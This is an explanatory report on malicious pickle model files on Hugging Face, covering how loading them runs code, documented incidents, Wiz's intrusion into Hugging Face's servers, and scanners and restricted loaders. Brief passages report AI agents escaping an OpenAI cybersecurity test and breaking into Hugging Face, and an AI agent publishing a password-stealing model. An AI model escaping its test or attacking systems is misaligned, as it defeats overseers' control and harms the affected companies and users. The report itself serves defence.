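# Malicious pickle model files on Hugging Face and the safetensors format

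## How loading a pickle model file can run code

Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. Many machine-learning developers use it to share trained models. A pickle file contains instructions that a program carries out when it opens the file, so whoever wrote the file can run code of their choosing on the computer that loads it. Attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Defenders have responded with programs that scan model files, loaders that refuse most code, and safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions.

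### The Hub and its model files

The Hugging Face Hub is a public website where people upload and download models, datasets and applications. It has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and over 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). That post, written by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and dated 3 September 2026, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company behind the Hub for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aim to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control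 of a key distribution point for AI.

People mostly download model files from the Hub. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which software keeps in multi-dimensional arrays called tensors. A model file stores the weights, sometimes with other objects that a program needs to rebuild the model. Serialization turns objects in memory into the bytes of a file, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, serializes with `torch.save` and deserializes with `torch.load`. `torch.save` writes a pickle-based file, as the worked example in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates.

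A pickle-based model file may be a bare pickle, but libraries often pack the pickle inside an archive such as a ZIP file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides loading into three stages: the library finds the pickle inside the model file, Python's unpickler interprets it, and the resulting objects make up the model. The danger is in the second stage. A file's name does not reliably show whether loading it will involve unpickling. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspect files for which the Hub had no valid scan result. They found that 685 needed pickle and 580 did not, and they could not access the remaining file.

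Estimates of how common pickle still is measure different things. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites one study that put pickle's share of open models at 80% in 2023, and another that found monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on the Hub rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. (A repository is the folder in which an uploader keeps a model's files. A download of one does not prove that anybody loaded a pickle.) Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based model files, with 9,544 such files in total. The most popular of the 929, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The 80% and 9.3% figures do not show a trend, because the first covers all open models and the second only popular new ones. Newer uploads probably do rely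 on pickle much less, but users of popular models can still expect to encounter it.

### A pickle is a small program

Python's unpickler is a simple stack machine, which means it keeps values in a pile and adds or removes them at the top. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, that the unpickler carries out in order. Most opcodes do something routine, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering several values into a list. Pickle has no opcodes for loops, conditions or arithmetic.

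Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* has a minimal example. A short Python script pickles the text "data I want to share with a friend" and then lists the five opcodes in the resulting file.

| Opcode | What the unpickler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | Reads the version of the pickle format, here 4 | Empty |
| FRAME | Reads the length of the block of bytes that follows | Empty |
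| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Puts the text on the stack | The text |
| MEMOIZE | Files the text under number 0 in a side table, the memo, so that later opcodes can refer to it again | The text |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top value | Empty |

Nothing here could hurt anyone. The file carries a string, and loading it gives the string back.

Text is easy to load because every copy of Python can already make a string, but objects of a developer's own design are harder. Hugging Face's page also gives an example of pickling an object that holds the value "42" and belongs to a small class called `Data`. A class is a template that defines what its objects contain and can do. The file for this object contains the names of the class, its module and one attribute, along with the value "42", but not the class itself. According to Python's manual page for *pickle*, the format stores classes and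 functions by name only, so the loading machine must be able to import the code under that name from its own installed software.

Two opcodes directly import a function or class and put it on the stack. GLOBAL reads the module and name from the file, right after the opcode, while STACK_GLOBAL takes both from the stack. The most general opcode for using what has been imported is REDUCE. It removes a group of arguments from the top of the stack and the function beneath them, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack.

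The lack of loops and arithmetic doesn't make pickles safe, because a pickle can import and call functions. It cannot contain a new function, but it can name an existing one, and Python includes functions that run text as code, such as `exec`.

Hugging Face's other example uses this. The script starts with another harmless string, "my friend needs to know this", and uses Fickling, an open-source tool for analysing and editing pickles, to put a few opcodes before the ordinary ones. When the file is loaded, GLOBAL imports `exec`. The next opcodes put one line of Python on the stack as text and wrap it as an argument. REDUCE calls `exec` on it, which displays a message that the user has "been pwned", slang for beaten by a hacker. The unpickler then reaches the original opcodes, which put the original string on the stack, and STOP returns it.

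The user of this file sees the message, then the data they asked for. If the added line of Python had printed nothing, they would have seen only the data. `exec` leaves an empty result lower on the stack, but STOP returns only the top value, so the loaded object is the same as the one from a clean file. An attacker can do the same with a neural network by adding instructions before those that rebuild a good model, and the victim still gets a model that works as expected.

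Inspecting a pickle file's contents after loading it is too late to prevent malicious code from running. `torch.load` returns an object only after the unpickler reaches the STOP opcode, and by then any calls earlier in the file have already run. A load that fails with an error may also have run malicious code, because the unpickler has already executed the opcodes before the error.

### What `__reduce__` is for

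Hugging Face's page builds its example by editing the file. Python also has a documented way to produce the same opcodes, meant for objects that pickle's usual method can't handle. By default, pickle records an object's class and attributes, then rebuilds the object by creating a blank instance and filling in the attributes. This doesn't work for an object that wraps an open file, for example, because the file has to be opened again.

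A class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which pickle calls when it saves an object of that class. The method returns instructions for rebuilding the object, usually as a tuple (a fixed list in Python) of two to six items. The first item is something Python can call, such as a function or a class, and the second contains the arguments for the call. The optional items cover the object's saved state and any contents to add after the object is created. Pickle translates the first two items into an import, some arguments and, typically, a REDUCE instruction.

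The `__reduce__` method runs on the machine of the person who saves the file, but the function it names runs on the machine of the person who loads it. Pickle does not require that function to have any connection to the object, so a malicious class can name one that has nothing to do with rebuilding it. The file contains only the instructions that `__reduce__` returned, so the victim does not need to have the attacker's class installed.

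REDUCE is the best-known way to make a pickle call something, but there are others. Hugging Face's page names GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE as the opcodes that pose a threat. A longer table compiled by Qin and colleagues includes several more that create objects from an imported class, as well as BUILD, which restores an object's saved state and can call one of the object's methods as it does so. Other opcodes change the contents of existing objects, including ones outside the model. Even an import alone carries some risk, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports it. The longer list is the better guide for designing a defence, because a tool that checks only for REDUCE would miss some of these routes.

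### Why Python's developers cannot patch it away

The Python manual has a warning near the top of its page on pickle: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." The 2009 manual for Python 3.1 already included a warning never to unpickle data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source. Pickle is working as its developers intended, so there is no bug to fix. An unpickler that could not import classes or call functions could not rebuild the `Data` object above, let alone a complicated model, and much existing software would stop working.

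One precaution the manual suggests is signing files, so that a recipient can detect tampering. On the Hub, uploaders can sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face says that a signature guarantees only where a file came from, not that it is safe. Signing helps a user who already trusts the uploader but does little for someone who finds a model from an unfamiliar account, which is a normal way to use the Hub.

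Model developers adopted pickle despite the warnings because it saves them work. It can represent nearly any Python object, often without extra code. JSON, the text format that the manual suggests as a safer choice, handles only a few basic types by default and no custom classes. Pickle also keeps track of objects that refer to one another, and files from older versions of Python generally still load in newer ones. A researcher can save a partly trained network, its settings and a few custom components in a single call. Accepting the security risk for this convenience was reasonable while files stayed inside the laboratory, but not once people began to exchange models with strangers.

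### Formats that carry code and formats that carry data

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 popular model formats and attributes the weaknesses it found to a trade-off between flexibility and security. The more kinds of object a format can rebuild, the more an attacker can do with it. Pickle and its variants were the least secure because they let a file create arbitrary objects.

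Later work divides the formats into two families, code-based and data-based. Code-based formats, including pickle, carry instructions for rebuilding objects. Data-based formats follow a fixed schema, which specifies the fields a file may contain and the type of each value. Qin and colleagues place safetensors in this second family, along with GGUF, another model format, and Protocol Buffers, Google's general-purpose format for structured data. The program reading a data-based file determines what happens to the values, and the format has no instructions for importing or calling code.

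A file that stores a model's structure as data can still cause code to run when it is loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing models made with another Python library. Both write a model's structure in JSON, which is plain data, but the JSON describes code objects that the loader turns back into code. Safety therefore depends on how strictly the loader checks those descriptions, and the researchers found checks missing. They conclude that such a model exposes its user to much the same threat as a code-based one. When they reported one of the Keras problems to Google, its security team replied that "models are code" and that loading an untrusted one is therefore like running untrusted code.

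Their argument is convincing for any format that stores a whole model, including how its parts compute. It is less convincing for a format that stores only tensors, since a list of numbers contains nothing for the loader to translate into code. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend storing the weights separately from the model's architecture, the description of how its layers fit together, which may need a richer format. The user still has to trust the source of the architecture code.

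A pickle file contains instructions that the unpickler follows when it loads the file, and defences can act on the file, the loader or the format. Python's `pickletools` module can list a pickle's opcodes without executing them, and model scanners build on this kind of reading to look for suspicious imports before anyone loads the file. A developer can also replace the unpickler function that handles every GLOBAL opcode with a version that refuses any name outside an allowlist. Switching to safetensors removes the instructions from the weights file altogether. Only this last defence gets rid of pickle, and it depends on uploaders publishing their weights in that format. For the pickle files that remain, Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, judged earlier defences to be either insecure or unusable with a substantial fraction of the popular models they studied.

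## What malicious models did on users' machines and on Hugging Face's servers

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a post from early 2024, describes a model on the Hub that could give a stranger control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog sells tools for storing and checking software, and its researchers had built a system that scanned every new model on the Hub several times a day. They concentrated on PyTorch and Keras models, which are popular and can run code in ways others had already published. The system flagged a PyTorch file in the repository baller423/goober2, uploaded by a new user whose account no longer exists.

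### What goober2 did

Whoever made the file appears to have used `__reduce__` to add Python code that ran during loading. The code checked the operating system, connected to a fixed internet address and attached a command line to the connection. This is called a reverse shell, and it lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Because the victim's machine opens the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The attacker gets the same access as the program that loaded the model, which on a data scientist's computer often includes passwords and company data.

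Some clues suggest that a researcher was behind goober2. The address in its code belonged to KREONET, a network that serves research institutions in South Korea. Soon after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with only the address and port changed, in other models. One was star23/baller13, whose name resembles that of the deleted account. The new address led to a data centre. The page for baller13 told visitors not to download it.

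This evidence does not identify the uploader. The connection went to a KREONET address, but attackers often work through other people's machines. JFrog pointed out that security researchers are not supposed to publish working attacks. Their demonstrations usually do something harmless, such as opening a web page or sending a signal to a server, whereas goober2 offered full control to whoever was at the other end of the connection.

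Hugging Face blocked baller8, another of star23's models, after several reports from users that it was dangerous. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users were victims, but it described no damage to any of them, and they may instead have inspected the file or seen a warning.

To learn what the uploader wanted, the researchers set up a honeypot, or decoy computer. They isolated it from sensitive networks, filled it with fake secrets and the applications a data scientist would use, and set it to record every command. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but nobody sent it any commands, and the connection ended abruptly after a day. The uploader may have been a researcher who had forgotten the experiment, or an attacker who recognised the decoy or wasn't watching.

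### How many malicious models there are

JFrog counted about 100 malicious models on the Hub, but probably fewer were real attacks. The company wrote that it had excluded false positives and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads". In the same post, however, it wrote that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and people who earn rewards for reporting security flaws to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One such model opened the calculator on a Mac.

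Both statements could be true if the researchers left such demonstrations out of the 100, but they did not explain what they counted as a demonstration. They suspected that their own main example came from a researcher. Most likely, they classified models by what the code could do, regardless of who wrote it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the flagged models were hazardous even if they might have come from other security researchers. According to the summary, only about 20% of them opened a reverse shell, while about half could hijack objects on a user's device, which is a much vaguer category.

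Zhao and colleagues made a wider measurement for *Models Are Codes*, also from 2024. They ran a scanner they had built, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug recovers any suspicious Python code from a pickle's opcodes and traces how data moves through it. For example, code that reads details of the computer and then contacts an outside server may be stealing information. The researchers also reviewed the results by hand.

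Researchers scanned 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a variant of it, and the other 15 used a Keras feature that can hold custom code. Pickle files in the collection contained 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name and that Hugging Face labels unsafe, but the researchers found no malicious use among them. Without manual review, a count of files with suspicious functions could have reached the thousands.

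Even the reviewed total includes demonstrations as well as attacks, because the researchers counted proofs of concept as malicious behaviour, alongside remote control and theft. Their worked example of a pickle with injected code came from an account called MustEr, and JFrog attributes another of that account's models to its own research team. Ten of the malicious models came from the uploader star23. Their reverse shells connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that the uploader was hiding behind intermediate servers. The total could also be too low, since the team could not open restricted models and its list of unsafe functions may have had gaps.

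The clearest theft reported in *Models Are Codes* was by a dataset's Python script, which took saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. Some datasets came with such a script, which ran when a user loaded the dataset. The researchers found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets.

A newer count comes from a tool that loads and runs each model and records its requests to the operating system. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used it on 105,000 Hub models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,600, but described only two as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times before they caught it. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it out.

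The higher rate doesn't show that attacks have become three times as common since 2024, because Zhao and colleagues scanned nearly everything on the Hub, including models several years old, while Ali and Case looked at six weeks of uploads with a different method. Their tool reports only harmful behaviour that occurs during the test, so it would miss code that waits for a later trigger. But if only two of the 41 were real malware, most of the others were probably tests or demonstrations, much as JFrog had observed two years earlier. These studies count uploads and don't establish how many people loaded the files.

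### Later pickle attacks

The security company ReversingLabs described two repositories whose PyTorch files opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *nullifAI* dates the case to February 2025.

Few people are likely to have loaded these files by accident. The uploader had packed them in a different archive format from PyTorch's usual one, so `torch.load` could not open them directly. The pickles inside were also broken, so loading an extracted one would fail, though only after the malicious code had run. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a test of a new method, partly because the uploader had not tried to imitate a popular model. It named no victims. It reported the files on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to detect threats in broken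 pickles.

One of the repositories was called glockr1/ballr7. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes that "ballr7" closely resembles the names JFrog had found a year earlier, and mentions signs that researchers were responsible. The same person may have made the earlier models, or someone may have copied them.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes several small pickle files with PyTorch's `.pth` extension that a suspicious account had uploaded to Hugging Face. Loading one made the computer download and run further programs, ending with a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control the machine. In one case, the trojan came from the same Hugging Face repository as the pickle. It then contacted a control server that the attacker had hidden behind a Cloudflare service to make it harder to trace.

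This is better evidence of malicious intent than a bare reverse shell, because the uploader had prepared a full set of tools and tried to conceal the server. It is still not conclusive, because the control software, VShell, began as a tool for authorised attack exercises, though criminals and suspected state-backed groups have since adopted it. It is also unclear whom the uploader expected to load the files. The three whose sizes Rapid7 lists are all under two kilobytes, far too small for a useful neural network, and the Hub already displayed a warning beside the files. Rapid7 named no victims.

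Attackers have also used files other than pickles. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports finding five malicious models in the GGUF format. A campaign in November 2026 combined pickle with other files in the repository. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. The agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from any real victim.

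### How Wiz got inside Hugging Face's servers

A malicious model can also threaten the company that hosts it. Hugging Face's Inference API let people try a model without installing it, so Hugging Face's servers had to load the model file. In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published the results of an attempt to break in this way.

Researchers copied gpt2, a small language model from OpenAI, and altered the copy so that loading it would open a reverse shell. They uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction. When Hugging Face's server loaded the pickle, the researchers could run commands on that server. A scanner's warning would not have prevented this, because Hugging Face let people run pickle models on its servers even after flagging them as dangerous. It allowed this because many developers still depended on the format. The researchers later built a version that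 answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when a message contained a secret keyword.

The code ran in a container, which separates a program from others on the same machine. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, ran this one on a cluster of machines rented from Amazon. Each machine could get credentials proving its identity from an internal Amazon service. Wiz's container could also reach that service, so the researchers obtained the credentials of the machine it was running on.

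Those credentials let them act as one of the cluster's own machines. They listed the programs running in the cluster and obtained secrets, the Kubernetes term for stored items such as passwords and access keys. Wiz said this proved that an intruder could move from one part of the cluster to another. It described the underlying weakness as common and often the result of Amazon's default settings.

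The researchers demonstrated those steps, but the evidence that they reached other tenants, meaning other customers whose work runs on the same infrastructure, is weaker. In its main post, Wiz wrote that it "could gain" access to other customers' models, and that the secrets could have had a significant impact in the hands of a malicious actor. In a shorter summary, Wiz wrote that the researchers did gain access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets.

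The main post, which gives the detailed account, describes no step at which anyone opened another customer's files. It is safer to conclude that the researchers obtained secrets that might well have let them do so and inferred the rest. Stopping there would not mean that access was impossible, since responsible researchers often stop before they reach private data.

### The shared store of Spaces images

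Wiz found a separate weakness, not involving pickle or any other model file, in Spaces, the service that hosts applications on Hugging Face's servers. A customer can supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image (the packaged application from which a container starts). Hugging Face carries out the instructions and then runs the resulting image.

The researchers first put their own code in the finished application, which was well isolated. They then moved the code to the build stage, which ran in a different environment and had a connection to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored the finished images. The registry also held other customers' images, and its permissions were loose enough that the researchers could have downloaded or replaced any of them.

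An attacker who replaced an image could have put malicious code into somebody else's application. Wiz found it had the access to do this but did not report altering a customer's image. Switching every model to safetensors would not have prevented this, because the code came from the build instructions.

### Fixes and Hugging Face's response

For the Inference API, Wiz recommended using a newer version of Amazon's credential service and limiting how many network steps its replies can travel, so that the machine can obtain its credentials but containers inside it cannot. For Spaces, it recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and restricting who can use them. It also advised any company that runs untrusted models to run them in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. These measures limit what a malicious file can do if it runs.

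Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, strengthened security where it runs models, and further separated those areas from its other systems. It gave few technical details, and it was using Wiz's security products by then, so the two companies' statements are not an independent check on the repairs.

Hugging Face also defended its decision to keep supporting pickle, arguing that many people used it for tests or other low-risk work and that a ban would disrupt them. "For now", it chose a middle ground between banning the format and doing nothing, with scanning, warnings and safetensors as an alternative. It warned that it might drop support for pickle in the near future, but more than two years later, people were still uploading pickle models to the Hub.

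In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face through the machines that process datasets, using a malicious dataset and no pickle model. As in Wiz's research, they started with code on one worker machine, collected credentials and spread through the wider system. OpenAI found that they got from that machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models.

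## Scanning model files and restricting the loader

Most pickle files on the Hub are harmless, so a useful defence has to stop the few dangerous ones without making the rest hard to use. Model scanners usually let the user decide whether to load a file, while restricted loaders refuse any function outside an allowlist.

### How the Hub scans a file

Every change to a repository on the Hub triggers a scan of its files, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. For a pickle, the scanner reads the opcodes without running them and lists every function and class they would import. It compares these names with lists of imports that Hugging Face considers safe or unsafe. The Hub then shows the imports next to the file, highlights any that look suspicious and labels the file safe, caution or unsafe. The scan would find one import, `exec`, in the documentation's example file that displays "you've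 been pwned", and none in a pickle that holds only text.

Hugging Face warns that this method is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking what they load. Its staff maintain the lists as best they can, but they do not audit Python packages for dangerous functions. A file with no badge may still be unsafe, because its scan may be unfinished or have failed.

The Hub also uses several outside scanners, including ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face's documentation warns that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, but Cisco, which develops it, has announced that it can now detect deserialization risks in common model files. In *SafePickle*, however, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) found that ClamAV 1.5.1 caught only 3.8% of the malicious pickles in one collection and 26.8% in another.

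Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. It also uses reports from bug bounty hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the product. JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds in a model file for malicious uses instead of only listing imports, which should reduce false alarms. Since October 2025 the Hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines many antivirus engines.

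If a scan marks a file as unsafe, the Hub displays a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. The current policy page does not mention blocking downloads, probably in part because blocking every flagged file would take down many working models. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

Hugging Face removes models once someone shows that they are malicious, as it did with the 13 repositories from the AI agent's campaign in November 2026. ThreatRoundup reported that one of those models had drawn no warning, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean that a model is safe.

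### Scanner designs

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, checks a file's imports against a denylist and passes the file if none are on it, so its developers have to anticipate every function an attacker might use. In *PickleBall*, Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. It missed nine of the malicious models, five of which used functions missing from its list, and flagged 16 of the harmless ones.

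Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, chose an allowlist of imports because a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* calls that impossible in practice. An import qualifies for the allowlist only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialization. To build the list, the company's engineers examined 3,000 pickle files from the Hub's top repositories and kept the harmless imports. In their own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

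Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it scanned, almost the opposite of Trail of Bits' result for clean files. They attribute this to a default allowlist that permits only a few of Python's built-in types. That list is far narrower than the machine-learning allowlist Trail of Bits tested, so the two figures don't really conflict. An allowlist works well only if its developers have studied the kinds of harmless files that people load.

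PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files, checks imports against an allowlist and a denylist. This lets it distinguish imports known to be dangerous from those it doesn't recognise.

Another option is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does, as Ali and Case did for their count of malicious uploads. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the opcodes. But the test machine may be running real malware, so it should contain nothing worth stealing and have no route to other systems. ModelTracer, an earlier tool of this kind, flagged none of the 252 harmless models in the *PickleBall* tests but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. It checked for models that started programs, made network connections or changed file permissions, but not for those that only read or wrote files.

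*ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper from July 2026, reports attacks that evade current model scanners.

### Why a function's name is not enough

Scanners that judge imports by name make mistakes because the same function can have harmless and malicious uses. An attacker could use `getattr`, for example, to fetch a dangerous function. YOLO models, which find objects in images, can use it to fetch the function that runs their detection step. Another harmless model that Qin and colleagues examined uses it to look up fixed training settings. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged both harmless models.

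To tell these cases apart, a scanner must determine which object `getattr` is called on, what it fetches and what the file does with the result, none of which appears in a list of imports.

SafePickle, a scanner by Ohayon and colleagues, does not use names. It calculates each opcode's share of a file's instructions, then uses machine learning to recognise the proportions typical of malicious files. On the researchers' own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, the best version had an F1 score of 90.01%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files caught.

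SafePickle's results on unfamiliar files are weaker. Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, where they report an F1 of 81.22%, above PickleBall's 76.09% but below PickleScan's 86.79%. The 81.22% looks doubtful because they also report that SafePickle caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 59% by the usual formula.

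A scanner's false positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless files it is tested on. In the same experiments, PickleScan flagged every harmless file in Ohayon and colleagues' collection but only about 7% of those in PickleBall's.

### The DITTO study

In an October 2026 study, Qin and colleagues examined how scanners handled the 9,544 pickle files in their sample of popular new repositories. The Hub had valid results for 8,859 of these files, labelling 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe.

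The researchers inspected the opcodes of all 21 "unsafe" files and judged every one harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` normally. They also found nothing malicious in the 685 pickle files that had no valid Hub result. They did not report inspecting the files labelled safe or caution, so the study does not show that all 9,544 files were harmless.

PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 files that the researchers had inspected, or 25.1%. The 21 files that the Hub's scanner had already flagged as "unsafe" raised this rate slightly. Among the other 685, it was still 22.8%.

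Qin and colleagues built a scanner called DITTO to work out what a suspicious import is for. DITTO lets the usual machine-learning library find the pickle inside the model file, then takes over before Python's unpickler can run it. It carries out the routine opcodes itself and replaces each risky import, call or change with a placeholder that records what the operation would have used. This produces a trace of the whole load without running anything dangerous.

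DITTO then works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that operation depended on. On average, this cuts the trace from 2,995 steps to 404. A large language model takes the remaining steps, describes how the file uses each risky import, and classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious. Its instructions state that loading a harmless model should only rebuild the model's structure and weights. In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing a string of code to `eval`, a function that runs text as Python.

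The researchers compared DITTO with three other scanners on PickleBench, a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read, so a malicious file that a scanner could not read does not count as a miss.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
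| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could read, so DITTO's biggest advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. DITTO's remaining mistakes mostly came from too little context, but in about a third of them the language model described harmless behaviour and still labelled the file malicious.

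These results need independent confirmation, because Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark. They made nine of the 92 malicious files themselves to test gaps in existing scanners, and most of the harmless files came from the same investigation that led to DITTO's design.

Detection also depends on the choice of language model. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed no malicious files in three runs, and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite classified every file correctly. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 malicious files, all obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted a preliminary test of this, which is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

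### False alarms when attacks are rare

If all 9,544 pickle files were harmless, a scanner with a 25.1% false-positive rate would flag about 2,400 of them, while one with a 0.7% rate would flag about 67.

*Models Are Codes* found roughly one malicious model in 7,800. At that rate, a collection of this size would contain about one malicious file. To find it, someone checking every alarm would have to look at about 2,000 harmless files with the first scanner and about 55 with the second. The comparison is rough because the one-in-7,800 figure covers models of all formats and includes demonstrations. Düzgün found even fewer malicious models in the GGUF format, five in a scan of 3,273,389 public repositories.

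DITTO's F1 of 0.966 on PickleBench would be lower on the Hub. Almost 9% of PickleBench files are malicious, so about 93% of DITTO's alarms are correct. If only one file in thousands were malicious, nearly all its alarms would be false, even with the same error rates.

The number of files to check depends on which labels people act on. In Qin and colleagues' sample, someone who investigated only the files the Hub labelled "unsafe" would have had 21 to check. Including those labelled "caution" would have raised the number to 3,019, about a third of all the labelled files. Few users are likely to investigate that many warnings, and those who get used to ignoring them could miss a real attack.

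### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader refuses any function outside its allowlist without judging whether the file is malicious, so it can also reject harmless files. PyTorch's restricted loader is called weights-only mode, and `torch.load` has used it by default since version 2.6, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

The weights-only unpickler checks each name in a pickle against a fixed table, whereas Python's ordinary unpickler would import whatever the pickle names. According to PyTorch's source code, the table mostly contains PyTorch's own tensor types and the functions that rebuild them. The weights-only unpickler cannot import anything else while it loads the file, so if a malicious file names `exec`, loading stops with an error before the call. It also limits some other opcodes, such as BUILD, which works only on a few approved types.

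PyTorch's developers announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change*. They cited an incident in which, by their account, a ByteDance intern attacked a large training cluster by inserting malicious code into checkpoints, the saved copies of a model.

Weights-only mode also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the mode does not allow. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the disallowed functions came from widely used libraries such as NumPy.

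A user whose file fails to load can add the missing function to the allowlist or turn off weights-only mode. PyTorch's error message advises doing either only if the user trusts the source, but turning the mode off takes a single setting. Some libraries turn it off for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions outside the allowlist. Anyone who loads a Flair model in the documented way therefore loses this protection, even with an up-to-date version of PyTorch.

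Weights-only mode has also had serious flaws. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), an April security advisory, described a way to run code despite the mode in versions before 2.6.0. Another flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, followed in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code, according to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). NixOS's page of the same title lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. Versions 2.6 to 2.9 have the safer default but not this fix, so users should run 2.10 or later.

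PyTorch's documentation warns that the mode does not prevent denial-of-service attacks, which crash or overload a program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. The manual page for *torch.load* still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." Like Zhao and colleagues, PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends keeping the weights separate from the model's code.

### PickleBall's policy for each library

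Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to accept more harmless models by giving each library its own allowlist. A Flair model may need Flair's classes, for example, but shouldn't need an audio library's. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the model class the user expects to load. It follows the types of that class's attributes and the functions that any `__reduce__` methods return. This produces a list of what such a model may import and a shorter list of what it may call. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds and needs repeating only when the library changes.

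PickleBall then replaces Python's usual unpickler and enforces the lists. If a file tries to import something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a harmless stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if it contains, say, old training records that refer to an unlisted class but aren't needed to run the model.

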